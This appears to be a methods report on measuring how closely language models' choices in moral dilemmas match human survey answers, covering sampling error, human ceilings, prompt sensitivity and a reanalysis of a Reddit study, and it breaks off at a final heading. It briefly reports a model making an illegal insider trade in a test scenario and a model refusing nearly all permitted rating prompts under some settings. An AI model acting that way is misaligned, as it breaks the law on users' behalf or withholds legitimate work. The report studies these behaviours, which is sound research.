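# Measuring whether an AI model's predicted choices match human choices in moral dilemmas

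## What is compared in a dilemma study

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a reply to a written prompt. To study the moral behaviour of these models, researchers often take moral dilemmas that people have already answered, put them to a model, and compute how closely its choices match the human ones. Some want to know whose judgement a model's advice resembles, since people ask models for advice. Others hope to use a model as a cheap substitute for survey respondents. Papers of both kinds tend to report a close match as "alignment" with human values, and a change in the match as a change in alignment. The meaning of such a result depends on what the researchers compared.

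### One dilemma and a hundred answers

In an invented example, a hospital porter sees a colleague take food from the ward kitchen for her children. He can report her to the manager (action A) or say nothing (action B). This is a dilemma item, meaning one scenario with a fixed set of actions. A hundred adults read it and each has to pick A or B, which makes it a forced choice. Sixty pick A, so the choice share of A is 0.60.

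Forcing people to choose can change which option comes out ahead. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a made-up vote in which 16 people must choose between X and Y, and X wins by 10 to 6. If the same people could also answer "undecided", the count might become 4 for X, 5 for Y and 7 undecided, which would put Y ahead. A choice share such as 0.60 therefore describes how people choose when "undecided" is not an option.

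To collect the model's choices, a researcher writes a prompt with the scenario, the two actions and an instruction to reply with one letter. A prompt condition is the exact wording of the prompt, including any changes such as a persona ("you are a nurse"), an instruction to weigh the consequences or a translation into Hindi. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce A on one run and B on the next. If 92 of 100 runs produce A, the model's choice share for A in that condition is 0.92.

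The 0.60 comes from a hundred people answering once each, and the 0.92 comes from a single system answering a hundred times. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) defend the comparison. They ask whether one deployed system's answers to repeated queries spread out the way human answers do, without treating the model as a population. That seems a fair question about a system that many users consult, but it doesn't justify reading the model's eight B answers as eight dissenting people.

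### Choosing, judging and forecasting

A prompt about the porter can pose at least three questions. "Would you report her?" calls for the model's own choice, "Is it right to report her?" for a moral verdict, and "Do people report in this situation?" for a forecast. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses nearly these words in scenarios about someone who witnesses a crime. It labels the answers with terms from social psychology: behavioural intention for the choice, injunctive norm for what people ought to do, and descriptive norm for what they typically do.

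The answers can differ without contradicting each other. Many people would agree that reporting is right, expect most porters to keep quiet, and admit that they would keep quiet too.

The "would you" wording is odd for a language model, which has no colleague or manager. The model's "own choice" can only mean the option it outputs when the prompt says "you". A one-letter answer does not establish whether a software agent with access to the hospital's email would send the report.

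The question "Do people report?" asks the model to forecast what people do, but the hundred adults said in a survey what they would do. Perhaps 60 of them say they would report and only 20 ever would. A model that answers "most people don't report" could then be right about hospital wards and still be marked wrong against the survey. A researcher who wants a forecast of survey answers has to ask for one and show the model the question that the respondents saw.

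Human surveys also differ in whether they ask what should be done or what the participant would do. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that gave the same people the same choices between kidney patients over many sessions. The paper notes that participants were asked who *should* get the kidney, not to whom they would give it. But in the second of its two experiments, each choice opened a window that began "You are about to give the kidney to" and named the patient, and participants had to confirm. So even a single survey can mix the two questions. When a study compares a model's "would you" answers with people's "should" answers, some of the difference may come from asking different questions.

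### One person, the majority, or the whole split

Even when the question is clear and the model has to forecast the survey about the porter, the target could be one named respondent's answer, the majority answer, or the 60 to 40 split.

If the model replies "A", it correctly predicts the majority's choice and that of Ruth, who picked A, but not that of Daniel, who picked B. The reply barely works as a forecast of the split because it gives no percentages. If a researcher reads it as "everyone picks A", the forecast for A is 40 percentage points too high.

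Over many runs the targets come apart further. Below, four invented models each give 100 answers, one for each respondent.

| The model's 100 answers | Answers equal to the majority's | Respondents matched | Gap from the human share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 100 | 60 | 0.40 |
| A 60 times, B 40 times, in random order | 60 | about 52 | 0 |
| A 60 times, but mostly for the wrong people | 60 | 20 | 0 |
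| Each respondent's own answer | 60 | 100 | 0 |

The 52 in the random row is the percentage chance that two independent 60–40 draws agree (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). In the next row, the model predicts A for all 40 people who picked B and for 20 of the 60 who picked A, so its share of A choices matches the human share exactly, but it predicts only 20 people correctly. A model that predicts every respondent's choice correctly agrees with the majority only 60 times in 100.

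The first two rows show that a model with no information about individuals matches more of them by always giving the majority answer (60) than by reproducing the human spread (52). On the same data, a model that shows no disagreement will therefore do better if a study scores each respondent separately, and a model that reproduces the spread will do better if the study scores the split.

To do better than 60, the model needs information that distinguishes Ruth from Daniel, such as their earlier answers or a description of their values. McElfresh and colleagues distinguish predicting the next vote of people whose earlier votes are on file, which suits a small panel of experts, from predicting the next vote of a random member of a large population, most of whom the researcher has never met. The second task is closer to a national poll. Dickerson and colleagues measure agreement with the majority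 and differences in choice frequencies, and run a separate test for individual preferences.

### Where the human answers come from

Most of the work in this report rests on four kinds of human data, and each suits some of these targets better than others.

The largest dilemma study used the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that went online in June 2016. In each dilemma, a car's brakes fail and it must either stay on course or swerve; each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, all in reply to the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Anyone could take part, so the respondents selected themselves, and 492,921 of them also filled in an optional survey on age, education, gender, income, politics and religion.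 In each session of 13 dilemmas, the site drew 12 from about 26 million possibilities, which varied the characters' age, sex, fitness, status, species and number, and made the other one entirely random. On average, there were fewer than two decisions per possible dilemma, too few to estimate a choice share for any single one, so researchers average over scenarios to estimate how much each attribute affects the choice (the average marginal component effect, or AMCE). Language models need the pictures described in words. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) described the two outcomes as "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked which was better for autonomous driving, which is close to the human question but not the same.

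UniMoral is much smaller and records far more about each person. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, started from 16 classic dilemmas in psychological tests, had a language model write variants, and added 200 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. A language model also wrote two mutually exclusive actions for each scenario. Paid participants recruited through the website Prolific then answered "Which action would you choose?" in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian or Spanish. Everyone filled in two standard questionnaires, one on moral values and one on cultural values, and wrote a short description of themselves. Participants in the longer version of the study also explained their choices and rated the principles and factors behind them. These details make UniMoral well suited to testing predictions of one person's choices. It is poorly suited to estimating the share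 of people who would choose each action, because only three people answered each scenario in each language, so the share can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The dataset's size is uncertain because the main text gives 5,256 instances, while the appendix gives 1,464 per language, or 8,784 in all.

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict they were part of and strangers judge them. As *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) explains, commenters who judge must use one of five tags: the poster is at fault (YTA), the poster is not at fault (NTA), everyone is at fault (ESH), no one is at fault (NAH), or the post needs more information (INFO). After 18 hours, a bot makes the tag in the highest-scored comment the official verdict, which may differ from the tag that most commenters used.

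Other researchers count the tags themselves. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) gathered 1,260,818 tagged comments on 7,500 posts, and 57% of the comments carry NTA. Many studies combine the verdicts into two categories. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) does this for posts with at least 50 judgments each, and *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) does it for 126,716 comments by 18,111 people. Adding NAH to NTA in this way raises the 57% to 64%. Researchers can also use the forum to make predictions about individuals. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) kept only commenters with more than five verdicts, about 13,000 people and 210,000 verdicts. The threads may have been in a model's training data. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939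 posts from January to March 2025 to reduce that overlap, but this precaution becomes less effective as newer models train on newer text. Commenters also usually judge something the poster has already done, which is not quite the same as choosing between two open actions.

Kidney-allocation studies come closest to the tidy survey about the porter. Participants see two fictional patients and choose which one should receive the only available kidney. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) built eight patient profiles from three attributes (aged 30 or 70, drinks rarely or heavily, otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). All 289 paid online workers judged all 28 pairs, so the data support all three targets. In the main survey by McElfresh and colleagues, two groups of 132 people judged 40 pairs each, and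 only one group had the option to flip a coin. Boerstler and colleagues tested people repeatedly, with 30 people in one experiment and 82 in another. Each person had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs were repeated in every session. Dickerson and colleagues later tested language models on material from all three studies.

### Some statistical terms

The 60 in the porter survey depends partly on who happened to answer. Another hundred adults from the same population might have split 55 to 45 or 66 to 34. Statisticians call the gap between a sample's share and the population's share sampling error. Nobody can observe it directly, since nobody knows the population's share, but one can estimate its typical size, the standard error. For a share *p* from *n* independent answers the formula is

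$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

or about five percentage points. Four times as many people would halve it. The same formula works for a model's choice share over repeated runs, with *n* as the number of runs, but then it describes only that model on that item in that prompt condition.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.504 to 0.696. If researchers repeated the survey many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's share.

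Large samples make these confidence intervals very narrow. In the Moral Machine data, the probability of sparing young characters is 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, with a standard error of 0.0008. Awad and colleagues left the intervals off their chart because they were too narrow to matter. The intervals reflect only sampling error, not any bias from players choosing to take part, which adding more such players would not remove.

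A p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed, under an assumption that the researcher hopes to reject, for instance that the population splits evenly over the porter. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. For 60 against 40, in either direction, an exact calculation gives 0.057, while the usual bell-curve approximation gives 0.046. Whether A counts as the established majority answer can therefore depend on which formula the researcher used.

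The p-value is neither the probability that the population splits evenly nor a measure of the size of a difference. With a standard error of 0.0008, even a preference of a quarter of a percentage point would have a p-value of about 0.002.

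## Building the human reference

The porter survey was convenient to work with because it asked a hundred adults for one answer each and kept every answer. Few published human references are like this. Researchers have to decide whom to ask, how many people should answer each item and what data to store, and these decisions limit the scores a model can get before it is tested.

### Whom to ask

Many dilemma studies recruit from online panels, whose members answer surveys for pay. Boerstler and colleagues accepted only Prolific members with an approval rating of at least 98% and at least 50 earlier submissions. Such rules keep out careless respondents but also select practised survey-takers. Panel samples can also be unbalanced by accident. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, opened their study to US and UK residents, but 95% of the 288 people they analysed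 were UK nationals and 70% were women.

Weighting can correct some of this. Suppose that 80 of the hundred porter respondents are under 40 and 52 of them pick A, while only 8 of the 20 older respondents do. If the two age groups are equally large in the population, the weighted share of A is (0.65 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.525, compared with the raw 0.60. The standard error rises from 0.049 to about 0.061, because 20 people now account for half of the estimate. Weights also correct only for traits the researcher recorded. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to spend time judging car crashes, and they may differ from people of the same age and politics who never looked at the site.

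Sometimes the humans and the models don't read the same text. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built a reference of 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments from "Am I the Asshole" posts of July to December 2024. To keep models from recognising the posts, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each one. They then kept only the 7.2% that the same model failed to trace back to the forum in three attempts. The precaution is sensible, but the commenters had judged the original posts, and the surviving dilemmas are probably not typical of the forum.

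The human answers may also be much older than the model. The Moral Machine opened in 2016, so a mismatch with a 2026 model could come from ten years of change in people's views. Researchers could check this directly by giving a sample of the old items to new respondents of the same kind and scoring the old answers against the new ones. In multilingual studies, they must also choose which country's respondents represent each language.

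### How many people per item

Suppose the population splits 60 to 40 for reporting the porter's colleague, and a dataset has three respondents per item. The majority label comes out as B whenever two or three of them pick B:

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

If people split 60/40 on a dilemma and the label is the majority vote of three respondents, the label records the minority view 35% of the time. All three respondents agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), which makes a contested item look unanimous. The first few extra respondents make the label only slightly more accurate.

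| People per item | Chance that the majority label is the minority view (true split 60/40) | Standard error of the share (true split 50/50) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 29 points |
| 5 | 32% | 22 points |
| 25 | 15% | 10 points |
| 101 | 2% | 5 points |

Kumar and Jurgens had three respondents per language for each UniMoral scenario. If Hindi and Russian speakers as a whole both split 60 to 40 in favor of the same choice, the majority labels from samples that small will still differ 46% of the time (2 × 0.352 × 0.648). Comparing languages by majority label would therefore produce many apparent cultural differences that are only sampling noise.

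Real labels do change when more people answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new answers per item for a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. In two of its item sets, every original label had a majority of only three out of five. The new majority differed from the old one in 25% of one set and 32% of the other. In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the original five said it definitely does, but 93 of the new 100 said they couldn't tell. Nie and colleagues had picked contested items on purpose, and the changes amount to only 4–5% of the full datasets. They also screened the new annotators strictly, so some labels may have changed because the annotators were more careful.

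Estimating the share of people who choose each option takes even more respondents. With 30 respondents on an item that splits people 50/50, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. With three respondents, a model that correctly predicts a true share of 0.60 will miss the recorded share by 23 points on average. Adding items doesn't reduce this average error if the score uses absolute errors, because overestimates and underestimates don't cancel.

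The dataset by Russo and colleagues averages 32 judgments per dilemma, so sampling error among the commenters would make even a perfect forecast miss by about 7 points on an evenly split dilemma. The GPT models missed by about 34 points on the most divided dilemmas, which is too much for sampling error to explain. Sampling error could easily explain a difference of two or three points on a single dilemma, though.

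The number of people needed per item depends on what the study measures. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found little improvement beyond 20 annotators per item when estimating how polarised opinions are. But if 20 people answer an evenly split item, the estimated share choosing each option still has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A researcher who can pay for 3,000 answers might ask three people about each of 1,000 items or 100 people about each of 30. The first plan covers more situations and suits a study that scores individual answers, but only the second gives usable estimates of choice shares.

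### What to store

A majority label is the same for a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split. Choice shares preserve that difference but don't show whether the same 40 respondents picked B on every item or a different 40 did each time. Individual answers preserve both kinds of information, and researchers can compute shares and majorities from them.

Even individual answers lose whatever the answer format leaves out. Russo and colleagues kept only the forum's "at fault" and "not at fault" tags and dropped the verdicts that everyone or no one was to blame. They say the two tags cover 98.6% of judgments, but the percentages they give for each, 27% and 63%, add up to 90%. Predicting one person's choices also requires a reasonable number of answers from that person. UniMoral's participants each judged thirty scenarios in the short version of the study but only seven in the longer one.

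Storing human labels as shares or as majorities can also change which method performs best. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz et al., 2025) used language models to label statements about migrants as showing solidarity, anti-solidarity, both or neither. It then tested which ways of correcting the models' errors with a sample of human labels best recovered the human trend over the decades. On the detailed labels, a correction trained on label shares correlated best with the trend in human shares. Corrections trained on majority labels correlated better with the trend in human majorities.

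Keeping disagreement makes careless answers harder to spot, because a lone dissenter may be sincere. Nie and colleagues therefore gave their annotators hidden test items on which over 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked anyone whose accuracy fell below 75%. Boerstler and colleagues added checks featuring kidney patients who would supposedly lose years of life from the transplant, and discarded every session in which a participant failed one.

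### The human ceiling

A model that knows nothing about individual respondents can agree with at most 60% of them on the porter dilemma, because that is the share who made the most common choice. Agreement of 58% would therefore be close to the limit. Over many dilemmas, this human ceiling is the average of the largest choice share on each.

People's agreement with each other is lower, at 52% for the porter, so a model can exceed it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) cites earlier simulations to support the general point that agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on a model's performance.

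Estimating the largest share from a few answers is also unreliable, because the estimate tends to be too high. With three respondents choosing between two options, it can only be ⅔ or 1, and for a true 60/40 split it averages 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × ⅔ = 0.76. An ideal model would score 60% against an apparent ceiling of 76%, so it would wrongly appear to have much room for improvement. In Inoshita's study of texts with an average of 3.41 emotion labels each, estimates of the unavoidable share of one program's errors ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator. The top figure is impossible, and the range is too wide to show whether most of the errors could be fixed or none could. Inoshita's checks supported only the claim that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

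Split-half estimation works with almost any score and needs no theory of why people disagree:

1. Divide the respondents at random into two halves, keeping each person in the same half for every item.
2. Treat one half as the human reference and score the other half against it, with exactly the score used for the model.
3. Repeat with new random divisions and average the results.

Each half is smaller than the full reference and therefore noisier, so the raw result makes people look less consistent than the full sample is. When the score is a correlation across items, the Spearman–Brown formula allows for this:

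$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe street images looked. Across 2,000 random splits of the ratings, the two halves correlated at 0.356 on average. The Spearman-Brown formula raises this to 0.525, which is the reliability of the average human rating. A model that predicted every item's true value exactly would correlate with the observed averages at the square root of the reliability, here about 0.72. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses that square root as its ceiling for semantic ratings, and two ways of estimating the ceiling agreed to within 0.005.

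The formula doesn't apply to gaps between choice shares, but the adjustment is easy to derive. With *n* respondents in all, the difference between the two halves has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{2}{n} + \frac{2}{n}\right)} = 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is twice the standard error of the full sample. For the porter survey that is 0.098 against 0.049. A model that forecast the true share exactly would typically miss the full reference by only half the gap between the halves, so a study that takes the raw half-to-half gap as its ceiling makes the test too easy. A simple fix is to score the model against one half as well, using as many model runs as there are people in the other half. A model with exactly the human choice shares would then get the same score, on average, as the people do.

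Running more random divisions removes the noise from the division itself, but not the uncertainty from having too few people or items. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) accounts for the uncertainty from items by drawing a new random sample of its test scenes for each of 10,000 divisions, so the interval around the human reference value also reflects the choice of scenes.

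### Close to human in the German debates

Kostikova and colleagues used random divisions of this kind on their parliamentary statements. Four or five trained student assistants labeled each batch using ten detailed labels, and the comparison covered statements with at least three human labels. For each statement, the researchers calculated each label's share of the human answers and its share of the votes from an ensemble of three language models. They measured the distance between two sets of shares by total variation, the proportion of answers that would have to change label for the sets to match.

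| Comparison | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Some annotators against the others, over ten random divisions | 0.45 |
| Three-model ensemble against the annotators | 0.49 |
| Single models against the annotators | 0.57–0.59 |
| Model predictions shuffled across statements | 0.75 |

The ensemble is 0.04 farther from the annotators than they are from each other, and this gap probably understates the difference between the models and the annotators. With at most five annotators, each human comparison compares one or two people with two or three, and groups this small often differ by chance. If opinion on a two-option item splits 60 to 40, two pairs of people will be 0.36 apart on average, while three model votes drawn from the same split would be only 0.30 from four annotators. An ensemble that reproduced human disagreement perfectly should therefore have been closer to the annotators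 than they were to each other. A two-option example can't show how much the gap understates the difference. Single models are at a different disadvantage, because each puts 100% on one label.

A model can also score about as well as humans overall and still make one-sided errors. The paper compares each annotator with the consensus of the others, using a standard accuracy score. On the detailed labels in the main test set, GPT-5 scored 0.50 and the annotators 0.48. But where the reference label was "mixed", the annotators chose "mixed" 42% of the time and GPT-5 only 27%. The human score fell to 0.30 on a second test set of older speeches, so a human score measured on one collection of texts doesn't apply to another.

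### When the same people answer again

People don't always give the same answer twice, though everything so far treats a recorded answer as that person's view. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed participants six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five people. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, and again 6–8 days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. Between the two sessions, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas, and more than half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma.

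To test whether people had changed their answers because they had thought the scenarios over, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. Those who had changed an answer were more likely to change again, which one would not expect if they had reasoned their way to a new view. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the scenarios had changed their mind on any of them.

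The kidney studies repeated the same choice many more times. Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer, so it can't fall below 50%. In the larger experiment, 52 of the 82 recruits gave enough answers to analyse. On three pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed, stability was about 99%. On three pairs where people disagreed, it was 86–88%, and only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable throughout.

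Someone with a stability of 86% picks the same patient on 86% of occasions, so their answers will differ between two sessions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), not 14%. The average across participants is lower, about a fifth, because stability varied. Some participants always chose the same patient, and others were near 50%.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version with eight patient attributes in *Moral Change or Noise?*. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The analysis covers only the 404 people, of 1,410 who started, with at least three valid sessions. Those who stayed may be more careful than those who dropped out, so the true instability may be higher.

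People's inconsistent answers limit how accurately a study can predict individual choices. If a person picks patient A on 86% of occasions, no model can be expected to match a single recorded answer more than 86% of the time, even with complete knowledge of her. A personalised model that scores 85% on the contested kidney pairs therefore has almost no room to improve. Keswani and colleagues found error rates 5–16% higher when predicting participants whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, and for these people the errors grew in later sessions. A researcher who saw only the rising error might attribute it to the model instead of the participants' instability.

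Unstable answers affect choice shares less, since one person's switch to A can offset another's switch to B. When each person answers once, the ordinary standard error already includes this noise. But instability can still move shares towards 50%. If 64% of people usually favour A, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, the survey will record about 60% for A (0.64 × 0.86 + 0.36 × 0.14). A model that matched people's usual answers would then appear to overstate support for A by four percentage points.

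Splitting the respondents in half doesn't show how consistently any one person answers, because each person answers each item only once. It also doesn't detect shifts in the whole group's answers from one week to the next, such as after a news story about transplants. Researchers who want to predict individuals' choices can estimate the ceiling on accuracy by repeating a few items for every respondent, ideally in a later session.

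## Getting the model's answer and measuring its noise

A language model, like a person, can answer the same question differently when asked again. It can also change its answer when a researcher rewords the prompt. The flip rate is the proportion of items on which the model's choice differs between two conditions, such as two wordings. The noise floor is how often the choice differs when the same model gets the same prompt again. A flip rate is evidence that the conditions matter only if it exceeds a noise floor measured in the same way.

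### Decisions that affect the recorded choice

Suppose a model picks "report her" in 80% of runs when the porter prompt lists it first and in 50% when it comes second. Averaging over both orders gives a choice share of 0.65, and the 30-point gap measures the model's bias toward the first option. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) has models pick the morally worse of two situations and presents every pair in both orders because of this bias.

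The order of the options matters most when the model has no firm preference. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options changed a model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs on ambiguous scenarios. Extra training, in which the model rewarded its own moral arguments, cut this to 6.6%. But its accuracy on fables with a clear moral fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, so a more consistent model is not necessarily more accurate.

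Wording is harder to balance than answer order, because there is no complete list of wordings. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) averages over several equivalent prompt formats as well as both answer orders. This works only if the formats have the same meaning. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how models that grade text respond to reworded instructions. They had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark because one of its templates reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every model look less consistent than it was.

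The prompt can ask for the verdict before or after an explanation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so an explanation written after the verdict can't influence it. When the explanation comes first, one that starts with the hungry children may lead to a different verdict from one that starts with the hospital's rules. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they reply, so they may reason about the dilemma even when the prompt asks for the verdict first. The reasoning setting is a poor guide to how much they write. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a low-effort reasoning setting produced no reasoning text in 96.5% of calls.

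Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At temperature 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and lower values favour the likeliest token more strongly. If a one-letter reply is A with probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the probability is

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

A model with *p* = 0.60 matches the porter survey exactly at temperature 1. At temperature 0.4 its choice share for A is 0.73, and at 0 it should pick A every time. The majority answer stays the same, but any score that compares choice shares will change.

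Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran DeepSeek V3.1 through the same insider-trading scenario 300 times at temperature 0, and the model made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs. At temperature 0.6, it did so in 53.3%.

If the model replies with a single letter and its token probabilities are available, the researcher may not need repeated runs, because the probability of "A" gives the choice share without sampling error. But some of the probability goes to other openings, such as the "I" of "I can't answer that". If the probabilities are 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.60 for everything else, a researcher who looks only at the two letters will record a share of 0.75 for A, although the model would usually write neither. When the model gives an explanation before its answer, the probability of "A"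 depends on that explanation, so the researcher still has to sample many explanations.

Questions asked in the same conversation can also influence each other. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about patients whose habits may have caused their illness. They ran ten sessions per condition, each imitating one study participant, with earlier answers still visible to the model. The results were much the same when they asked each question in isolation. Individual models often gave the same answer in more than half of the sessions, so answers from ten sessions with one model vary much less than answers from ten people.

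Refusals need their own category. Suppose that in 100 runs a model picks "report her" 54 times and "say nothing" 6 times, and refuses 40 times. Dropping the refusals gives "report her" a choice share of 0.90. If the model refused mostly in runs where it would otherwise have said nothing, that figure is far too high. Researchers should therefore report the refusal rate alongside the share.

Changing a model's settings can also change which items it refuses. In Huang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating prompts about two veterinary dilemmas under two settings, and none under a third that gave it a reasoning budget. Automatic refusal flags can be wrong. Of 121 flagged replies by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 were real answers that declined only to put a moral question on a number scale.

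### The Reddit fragility study

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva, tested several of these choices on its 2,939 Reddit posts. It ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all at temperature 0.4. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the study's methods are of more lasting use than its exact rates.

Four models judged every original post three times each, for a total of 35,268 judgments. They chose among the forum's five verdicts, and the prompt defined NTA (not at fault) as blaming the other party. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 altered versions of each post. The four models judged each version once, adding 129,156 judgments. A flip is a verdict on an altered post that differs from the most common of the three verdicts on the original.

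| Model | Published noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Other edits added a persuasive line, for instance that the narrator's friends thought she had overreacted. These persuasive edits changed 10.8% of verdicts, but a change may be justified when the added line contains new information.

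The point-of-view versions were retellings of the story in the third person (27.3% flips) or in the first person without Reddit vocabulary (21.3%). The question in the prompt also changed, from whether the poster was "the asshole" to who was in the wrong or at fault, and so did the answer labels. The 24.3% flip rate across these versions therefore combines the effects of a new narrator, a new question and new labels. Asking the new question about the original posts would help separate these effects.

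For the last two columns, the story stayed the same and the instructions changed. The models either explained before they judged or received the instructions in the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation. The share of verdicts that blamed exactly one side also changed, from 71.0% in the standard set-up to 78.8% with the instructions in the system prompt and 67.2% when the explanation came first.

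Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such protocol choices matter more than anything else they tested. But the 22–23% flip rates are not comparable with the 7.5% and 24.3%, because they come from only 100 unaltered posts per model, chosen so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts 25 times. In the full dataset, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. The balanced sample therefore overrepresents posts whose verdicts change easily. With 100 posts, each model's figure also has a margin of error of 6 to 10 points. A fair comparison would test every kind of change on the same posts and measure repeat noise on them too.

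In another condition, the models received only the post, with no question. A different model sorted their free-text replies into the five verdicts, and 55% differed from the verdicts in the standard set-up. Some of this difference must come from the sorting. On 59 replies, the sorting model agreed with two human annotators 47.5% and 55.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. The models also often gave advice without blaming anyone, so 21% of the free-text replies contained no verdict.

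### Are the surface flips only noise?

The 7.5% flip rate for surface edits and the noise floor of 4–13% measure different things, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the first as lying within the second. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three identical runs didn't all give the same verdict, so one differing run is enough for a post to count. A flip compares a single new run with the majority verdict of three earlier ones. One differing run among those three rarely matters because the other two still form the majority.

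The size of the mismatch is easy to work out for an item with two options. If the model picks A with probability *p* on every run, the chance that three runs are not all the same is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

The majority of three runs is A with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and a new run then differs from it with probability 1 − *p*. Adding the corresponding term for B gives the chance that a new run differs from the majority:

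$$p(1-p)\,[1 + 4p(1-p)]$$

| Chance of picking A | Three runs not all the same | New run differs from the majority of three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 27% | 12% | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 63% | 39% | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |

The ratio always lies between one third and two thirds, so the average of 8.3% becomes a matching noise floor of about 2.8–5.5%, which is below the 7.5% for surface edits. This correction is calculated from the paper's definitions, and the paper does not report it.

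The matching floor is 1.3–2.6% for GPT-4.1, 2.1–4.1% for Claude and 3.3–6.5% for Qwen. All three models flipped more often than that after surface edits, and GPT-4.1 and Claude exceeded even their uncorrected floors. Repeat noise could explain all the flips only for DeepSeek, which had a flip rate of 8.2% and a floor of 4.5–8.9%.

Each post had five possible verdicts rather than two, which can push the ratio above two thirds. But even if every unstable post had split evenly over all five, the matching floor would be only about 7%. So surface edits probably change some verdicts, perhaps two to five in every hundred beyond what repetition would change. The effect is small, and the paper is right that other changes to the prompt flip many more verdicts. A fourth run of the original posts, scored exactly like the altered ones, would have measured the matching floor directly.

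### Separating the answer from its form

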